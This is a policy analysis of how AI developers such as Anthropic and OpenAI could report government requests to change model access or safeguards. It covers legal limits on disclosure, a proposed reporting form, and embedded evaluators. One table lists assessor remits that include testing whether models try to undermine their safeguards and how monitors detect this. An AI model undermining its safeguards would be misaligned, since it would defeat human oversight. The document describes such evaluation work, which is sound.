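| The Army asks it to drop a usage limit during talks on an unclassified contract | A confidentiality agreement, or the disclosure clause in an existing contract | Everything if neither applies; otherwise only what the agreement or the contracting officer allows |
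| An intelligence agency commissions a classified custom model | Classification and the company's clearance | No secret details; the model's existence or a total only if these are unclassified and the agency permits it |
| A White House office informally asks it to delay a release | Usually nothing, unless it has signed a confidentiality agreement | Everything except classified test results |
| The Commerce Department orders it to cut off foreign users | Usually nothing, apart from any classified evidence | The order, the models affected and how it complied |

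Whether the developer can publish the Army's request depends partly on when the Army makes it. If the two sides have no contract yet, the disclosure clause does not bind the developer, which can publish the proposed wording and its answer. If they are amending a contract that contains the clause, the developer needs approval to publish the same wording. The clause exempts information that is already public, so after a leak the developer could discuss what reporters had published, but could not correct their account with unpublished details.

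Anthropic has openly described its dealings with the Pentagon. One day after the company received a letter designating it a supply-chain risk, Amodei (2026) disclosed the letter and explained which customers it affected. Another developer might not be able to do the same if its agreement contains stricter terms.

The developer might have to leave the classified custom model out of its report altogether. The existence of custom models for national security isn't always secret, as Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov shows. But the name of the agency, the model's tasks and the changes to its refusals may all be secret. The developer could ask the government to let it publish a total that includes the model. If the government refused, the developer could still state that its figures exclude classified requests. It would have to include that statement in every report, whether or not it had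 received any classified requests. Otherwise, adding the statement would reveal that it had received one, much as removing a warrant canary would.

No general law requires a developer to keep quiet about an informal request to delay a release, so the main risk of disclosing one is displeasing officials. However, under the review framework of Executive Order 14409, the government may classify the tests that decide which models the framework covers. A developer could still say that it had delayed a model at the government's request, but perhaps not which test score had worried officials.

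Publishing only a total of four would avoid describing the Army's proposal, but the disclosure clause would still apply because it covers any information about the contract, including the fact that it added one to the total. A cautious developer would ask the contracting officer to approve the table's format before the first report, and would ask again only if a new entry went beyond that format.

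### Spending records, information requests and lawsuits

Even if a developer publishes nothing, federal spending records show the supplier, the agency, the amount and a short description of the purchase. They leave out classified contracts, and the Pentagon's data appears only after a 90-day delay. "Other transaction" agreements are also often missing, which probably helps explain why the Congressional Research Service found only one small Anthropic contract on USAspending.gov. Refused requests do not appear either, because they involve no payment.

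The Freedom of Information Act reaches further, because anyone can ask an agency for its emails and draft contracts. It applies to the agency and not to the developer, and several exemptions matter for requests about models:

- **Exemption 1** covers properly classified information. An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. One such statute protects proposals for the Pentagon's other transactions for five years.
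- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential business information.
- **Exemption 5** covers an agency's internal deliberations. It would protect a memo between Pentagon officials, but not normally an email exchanged with a company that is negotiating in its own interest.

The developer can influence whether the fourth exemption applies. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that business information counts as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government on the understanding that it will stay private. Agencies generally consult a company before they release its information, and the company can object. A developer that regularly published the terms it negotiated would find it harder to argue that those terms were confidential. Its reports would therefore also help people who request records from agencies.

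The Act can still fail to make a contract public for years. Trope notes that Google's contract for Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that Google employees opposed, is not publicly available.

Documents come out in court only if someone sues, but customers can sue as well as developers. According to HSF Kramer, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the June directive because its Canadian teams had lost access to Anthropic's models. A similar lawsuit could reveal an order that both the developer and the government preferred not to discuss. But judges can seal sensitive filings, and the government can withhold state secrets, as it did in Twitter's case.

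### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about the main risks it faces. The test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft of its registration document (an S-1) on June 1, less than two weeks before the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The public version appeared on October 26. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Reuters had already seen a version of the prospectus. In *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), published by Business Standard, Reuters reported that Anthropic described three government actions: President Trump's order to federal agencies to stop using its models, the supply-chain designation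 and the June export restrictions. The company warned that it could face more measures like the June restrictions and might suffer "material revenue losses".

The filing also covers pressure that has not yet taken a legal form. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed possible investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The company also cited the White House's framework for reviewing models before release.

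As described in press accounts, the filing contains more about government pressure than any AI developer's transparency report. But every past government action in those accounts was already public, and the filing's purpose is to explain how such actions could cost investors money. If Anthropic had quietly loosened a safeguard for an agency without affecting its own revenue or legal position, it would probably not have had to disclose the change.

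Readers can also disagree about what such general warnings cover. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the filing may omit the risk that the government takes control of the company, while Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks the filing describes. An investor could not learn from either reading whether an official had ever raised the idea with Anthropic.

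Securities law works even less well for the largest companies, because a lost military contract that could matter to investors in a young AI developer could be too small to matter to investors in Microsoft or Alphabet, Google's parent company. Securities and Exchange Commission rules also forbid classified information in a prospectus and call for a statement from the relevant agency in its place.

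### AI transparency laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act require developers to disclose information about their models, but not the requests they receive from governments.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A custom model for an intelligence agency might count as a modified version, but the report would cover its intended uses and restrictions, not who asked for the changes. Developers may redact their documents to protect national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

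The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also centres on safety frameworks and incident reports, and it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A government's request to weaken a safeguard is not in itself an incident under either state law. If the weakened model later caused serious harm, the developer might have to report the harm but not the request.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its confidentiality article mainly binds regulators and others who enforce the Act, so a developer could normally reveal that the AI Office had asked to evaluate its model. The Act also requires public authorities to register certain high-risk systems they use, but entries for policing and migration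 go in a non-public section. The registrations don't include what an authority asked the developer to change.

### Developers in Britain and China

A British developer would face a similar division between classified and unclassified work. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for government contractors, as well as officials, to disclose defence information without authority if the disclosure is damaging. The Act would not normally stop a developer from describing an ordinary commercial negotiation or a polite request to delay a model.

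Britain has a secrecy rule for government-ordered changes to products, which the United States largely lacks. The technical capability notices reportedly used against Apple bind telecommunications operators, a term the law defines broadly enough that it might include chatbot providers. If it does, the government could order some surveillance-related changes to a chatbot, and the developer would need permission to reveal that the order existed.

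A Chinese developer can publish much less. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. The country's state secrets law covers science and technology as well as defence, and gives officials wide discretion over what counts as secret. China's internet regulator does publish lists of the generative AI services that have completed registration, so outsiders can see that a Chinese chatbot went through a government review, but not which changes officials requested before they approved it.

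## What a credible report on model access would contain

Nobody appears to have published a form for reporting model-access requests, but much of what campaigners want from reports on user data applies here. According to Ross, they want companies to name the government body behind each request, because a single total can combine requests from agencies with very different legal powers. They also want totals for each legal authority, and enough context to understand why a company complied.

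A report on model access could have seven fields for each request. In the table, "new" marks anything inferred from the 2026 disputes rather than taken from a published proposal.

| Field | What the company would enter | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting body | The agency and office, and any contractor or cloud provider that passed the request on | Ross for the agency; new for the intermediary |
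| What it sought | Use of a model, a custom model, changed safeguards or training data, contract terms, testing, or a limit on release | Ross for safeguards and training data; Forethought for use; new for the rest |
| Legal basis | The statute, order or contract, or "none" | Ross; new for "none" |
| Pressure | Any consequence of refusing that officials mentioned | New |
| Response | Agreed, agreed in part, refused or still negotiating, with reasons | Ross |
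| Change made | What the company changed in the model, its safeguards or its terms | Forethought in part; otherwise new |
| Withheld | What the entry leaves out, and why | Turner's framework in part; otherwise new |

In the pressure field, a company would only have to record what officials said would happen if it refused, such as the loss of a contract or new export controls.

The last field needs an answer every time, even if the answer is "nothing", so that it does not work like a warrant canary.

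Companies should also explain why a type of request is missing from their reports. Ross mentions that some telephone companies refuse every private request for data and therefore publish no figure for such requests, which a reader could mistake for an omission. A developer that never builds custom models could say so in one line.

### The form for January to June 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a report, but public facts are enough to fill in much of the form for both. A cell is marked "blank" where the known public sources don't contain the answer.

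**Anthropic**

| Field | Military contract terms | Use of Mythos | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting body | Department of Defense | NSA and NASA | Commerce Department |
| What it sought | An "any lawful use" clause | Use of a new model | An end to access for foreign nationals |
| Legal basis | None for the demand itself | **Blank** | Export-control directive |
| Pressure | Threats of a supply-chain designation and of the Defense Production Act | **Blank** | A binding order, with 90 minutes to comply |
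| Response | Refused to drop two limits | Apparently agreed | Cut off all users, then negotiated |
| Change made | Agreed to drop its other limits | **Blank** | Access suspended, then restored; any change to safeguards **blank** |
| Withheld | Most of the draft contract wording | **Blank** | Details of the negotiation |

**OpenAI**

| Field | ChatGPT for GenAI.mil | Use on classified networks | Release of GPT-5.6 |
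|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting body | Department of Defense | Department of Defense | Two White House offices |
| What it sought | A custom version for unclassified tasks | Use "for all lawful purposes" | A launch limited to approved partners |
| Legal basis | **Blank** | Contract, partly published | None |
| Pressure | **Blank** | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| Response | Agreed | Agreed, with three stated limits | Agreed, but opposed a permanent arrangement |
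| Change made | **Blank** | Surveillance terms tightened after signing | Launch restricted; any change to safeguards **blank** |
| Withheld | **Blank** | The rest of the contract and the Pentagon's first proposal | **Blank** |

Some cases are hard to classify. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for federal agencies before the White House made its request, but it is unclear whether the agencies asked for the preview or OpenAI offered it. As of May, the Pentagon's list of eight suppliers for classified networks included OpenAI, but this may simply reflect the February agreement. The proposal for "minimal refusal rates" may date from 2025.

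Eleven of the 42 cells are blank, and two more are partly blank. The pressure field is blank in all four cases where the company agreed, and filled in for the two where it refused or received an order. Officials may have applied no pressure in those four cases, or the companies may have given in to pressure without saying so. OpenAI could settle this for its three entries by writing "none", if that is true.

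None of the six entries shows how a model's behaviour changed. The public has learned about contract terms and about who could use a model and when, but not whether officials got any developer to retrain a model or loosen a safeguard during those six months.

Listing the entries together also connects facts from separate news stories. By April the NSA was reportedly deploying a new model from a company that its parent department had designated a supply-chain risk. OpenAI, which had just signed with the department, had said the NSA would need a separate agreement to use its models.

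### Why a count is not enough

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, lost government business and had to switch off two models, while OpenAI signed a military agreement and restricted one launch. A table of totals would make their half-years look alike, because each company has three entries.

The totals also depend on small decisions about what to count. Anthropic's total is four if Hegseth's ultimatum counts separately from the demand it was meant to enforce, and OpenAI's is also four if the preview of GPT-5.6 counts as a request.

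Counts are more informative for user-data requests than for model-access requests because user-data requests are more numerous and more alike. Most of OpenAI's 794 requests sought records or conversations from particular accounts, so a sharp rise suggests that investigators are turning to ChatGPT more often. A rise from three model-access requests to six could mean three more routine purchases or three attempts to remove safeguards. Counts can mislead even for user data. Ballard and Parsons note that the number of requests Telus reported did not show how many customers were affected, as Telus itself acknowledged.

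Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* has a stricter counting rule. When several agencies use one contract, his review panel would assess and count each agency's use separately. Under that rule, the 2025 deal that offered Claude to all three branches of government would produce an entry for every agency that accepted the offer. A company could not hide a sensitive use inside a broad contract, but readers might still overlook it among dozens of routine entries.

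A short entry would help readers tell them apart. For the White House request, OpenAI could have written: "In June 2026, two White House offices asked us to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. They cited no legal authority. We agreed and restricted the launch." This entry would reveal no test results or model weaknesses.

In written entries, the company chooses the words, so it can make a suggestion sound like a threat or a concession sound like a clarification. Fixed categories limit this because the company has to put "agreed" or "refused" next to its description. They also let readers compare companies. Where naming an agency would reveal too much, the company could use a broader label such as "an intelligence agency". Turner's yearly report would similarly group contracts by type of agency and level of classification.

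Delaying publication can protect a negotiation or an unreleased model, but the length of the delay has to be fixed in advance. If companies could wait until a dispute was over, Anthropic could still be withholding its entry on the Pentagon's demand, because the lawsuits continue. With a one-year limit, it would have to publish the entry in 2027 whatever happened in court. A company could publish most entries after six months and wait the full year only when it could give a reason.

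### What a company could leave out

Readers cannot tell what a report leaves out. Ballard and Parsons point out that outsiders struggle to learn how a company produces its report when no law regulates it. They add that accurate figures can conceal a company's efforts to coach officials on how to obtain data. A developer could likewise report that an agency had asked for a custom model without mentioning that its own sales staff had suggested it.

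As a safeguard, a developer could number every request in an internal log as it arrives. An auditor could then compare the log with the published report and ask about any missing number. This would not catch a request that nobody logged.

A narrow definition of a government request can have the same effect as an omission, as when social media platforms leave out posts that officials flagged under the platforms' own rules. Ross quotes Farieha Aziz, who argued in 2020 that companies should count regulators' reports separately because regulators have far more resources than private individuals to look for such posts. Many civil society experts use the test of whether the company would have acted without the official's prompting. That test would also cover Anthropic's work to make Claude usable for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

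#### Requests that reach the developer indirectly

Agencies often buy AI models through a cloud provider or a defence contractor. If an agency asks the contractor for fewer refusals, and the contractor passes this on as its own technical requirement, the developer may not know a government is involved. Each company could also leave the request out of its report, assuming the other would include it.

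Turner's framework addresses a similar problem by requiring contractors to accept its limits on use and impose them on everyone further down the chain. An agency would also have to notify the developer before giving another agency access to the model. A developer could use the same contracts to require resellers to tell it when a government requests a change. Large cloud providers might refuse this term if a small developer proposed it.

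#### Requests that executives may not hear about

Employees with security clearances may know about requests they cannot describe to the people who sign the report. Under Turner's framework, the company could not cite classification to hide a contract's existence, agency, general category or stated purpose from the review panel.

Turner argues that the unclassified summaries written by the panel's cleared members are the company's own work and that the government has no authority to classify them. This is doubtful when a summary relies on classified facts, which can include the existence of a contract. His framework allows for the possibility that sharing a summary is illegal. The company would pay for an outside lawyer for any employee whom officials warned against sharing one, and the employee could stop if the lawyer found a real legal risk. The company would also turn down contracts whose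 secrecy rules made the panel's oversight impossible, a condition that few developers who want classified work are likely to accept.

#### Use after delivery

A report on requests cannot show how an agency uses a model after gaining access. An agency using Claude Gov could move from translating documents to choosing targets without making a new request. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, but its staff would still need to notice such a change.

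Under Turner's framework, the company could supply isolated networks only with models built for one task, such as translation, with other abilities removed as far as possible. Licences would expire after twelve months, so the agency would have to confirm its purpose again. A reporting form could draw on this by stating, for each agreement, when the licence ends and whether the developer can observe how the model is used. Readers would then know which entries describe only what the developer knew at delivery.

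### What embedded assessors can check

Both companies have recently let outside evaluators work inside them. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its offices and internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions of certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

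These terms are better than the earlier ones. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a review that came out later that month and to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions.

A developer with the power to redact can withhold much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. In its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

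The same assessment also shows what an insider can contribute. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain and thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An assessor who compared a published list of government requests with the internal log could find the same kind of gap.

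For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted report from Anthropic and reviewed the redactions in the public version. An assessor could do the same for the "withheld" field and say, without revealing the secrets, whether the reasons given were honest.

#### The terms at OpenAI

Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access to OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

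Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail. Transluce staff will have six weeks of access, starting in December, and can see more than initially agreed only with OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule could keep a custom government model out of any public assessment.

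Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive a complete, unredacted report. If the same terms applied to government requests, directors could see what the public version left out.

Another of OpenAI's rules would be a serious obstacle. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Many informal government requests leave no document, so an employee's memory may be the only evidence. OpenAI could then block the finding by refusing to confirm it, although Apollo is allowed to disclose such refusals.

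Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a pilot with a team of six for four months. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

#### No published remit covers government work

The assessors have other jobs to do.

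| Company | Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models, including the effect of AI on the pace of its research |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their safeguards, and whether anyone would detect it |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, and the systems that monitor models |
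| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |

None of these remits mentions government requests, military contracts or custom models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but describes the whole programme as a way to assess the risks of building Anthropic's models. No title on METR's *Updates* page up to early November concerns military use or government requests for models. This is weak evidence of the same focus, because a risk assessment could discuss a government model in passing.

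Extending an evaluator's remit to cover government requests would require different expertise and access, as well as a change to the agreement. Anthropic looks for evaluators who can measure what advanced models can do. Someone checking a list of government requests would need to understand procurement and have access to lawyers, sales staff and draft contracts. They would also need a security clearance to check classified requests.

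Assessors would need independence from the government too. Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work for the state, but here the state is making the requests. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. Such support could work well for testing models, but an assessor who relied on government money would have a conflict of interest when reporting on the government's requests.

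### Other ways to check a report

**Cleared auditors** could read the classified entries. If Turner's panel doubted a summary from its own cleared members, it could send in another cleared person, possibly from outside the company, to write a second one. But the government decides who may see its secrets, so the agency that made a request could tell an auditor they had no "need to know", as the FBI told Twitter's lawyer.

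**Signed statements** would make an executive personally responsible for the report. The chief executive could state that it includes every request the company knows of, except those the law forbids it to mention. A false signed statement would be harder to excuse than a missing entry in a table. But an executive without a security clearance knows only what cleared colleagues may share about classified requests, so the company's senior cleared official should sign as well.

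**Protection for employees** matters most for requests that were never written down. Turner's framework would let staff report concerns anonymously and get a response within ten business days, with a separate route for classified programmes. A panel member who resigned over how the company had handled a finding could tell the AI staff the general reason without asking permission. Existing law protects defence contractors' employees who report lawbreaking or gross waste. Leaving a request out of a voluntary report may be neither, so an employee who exposed the omission might have no protection.

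**Government records** let outsiders check the report without relying on the company. Reporters could compare its entries with contract databases, court filings and emails released under freedom of information law. Entries that name the agency and month would help them request the right records. This would work best for signed, unclassified agreements. It would seldom reveal a phone call that led to a change in a safeguard, which is the kind of request a company could most easily omit.

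An assessor with access to the log of requests and to staff would add the most credibility to a report, provided the company could not redact a finding that a request was missing. No developer has offered anyone that access.

### Voluntary, industry-wide or required by law

OpenAI or Anthropic could add the seven fields to its next half-yearly report, at least for requests that no contract or classification rule covers. Neither company would need a new law or an agreement with competitors. The first company to do so would take the greatest risk, because officials could single it out, and readers might think it received more requests than rivals that didn't report them. The company could also stop publishing whenever the entries became embarrassing.

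A common form would reduce both problems and make the reports comparable. The Global Network Initiative might be able to administer one. Ross explains that for almost 20 years it has assessed how its members apply its principles, using an independent process that involves people from outside the industry. But those principles concern free expression and privacy, so it would have to decide whether the form should cover a dispute over autonomous weapons.

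Developers can make joint commitments. According to Anthropic, companies that recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An agreement to report on government requests would need a different host, because the White House made one of the requests in the form.

Only a law could make unwilling companies such as xAI publish these reports. A law could also override confidentiality terms in unclassified contracts, penalise false reports, protect employees who expose them and require agencies to keep matching records.

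Such a law would be unusual, because mandatory transparency reports seldom cover the government's own demands. Legislators might also exempt all national security work, and a broad definition of that work would remove five of the six entries for early 2026. A narrower exemption could work like the one in California's SB 53, letting developers redact sensitive details if they describe what they removed.

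A weak law could also give companies an excuse to publish less than they had before. Turner's framework addresses this problem for its limits on military use. A company could retire a limit in favour of a new law only if the chief scientist and at least five of the seven panel members agreed that the law was as strict. A developer could similarly promise to keep publishing any field of its reports that the law left out.
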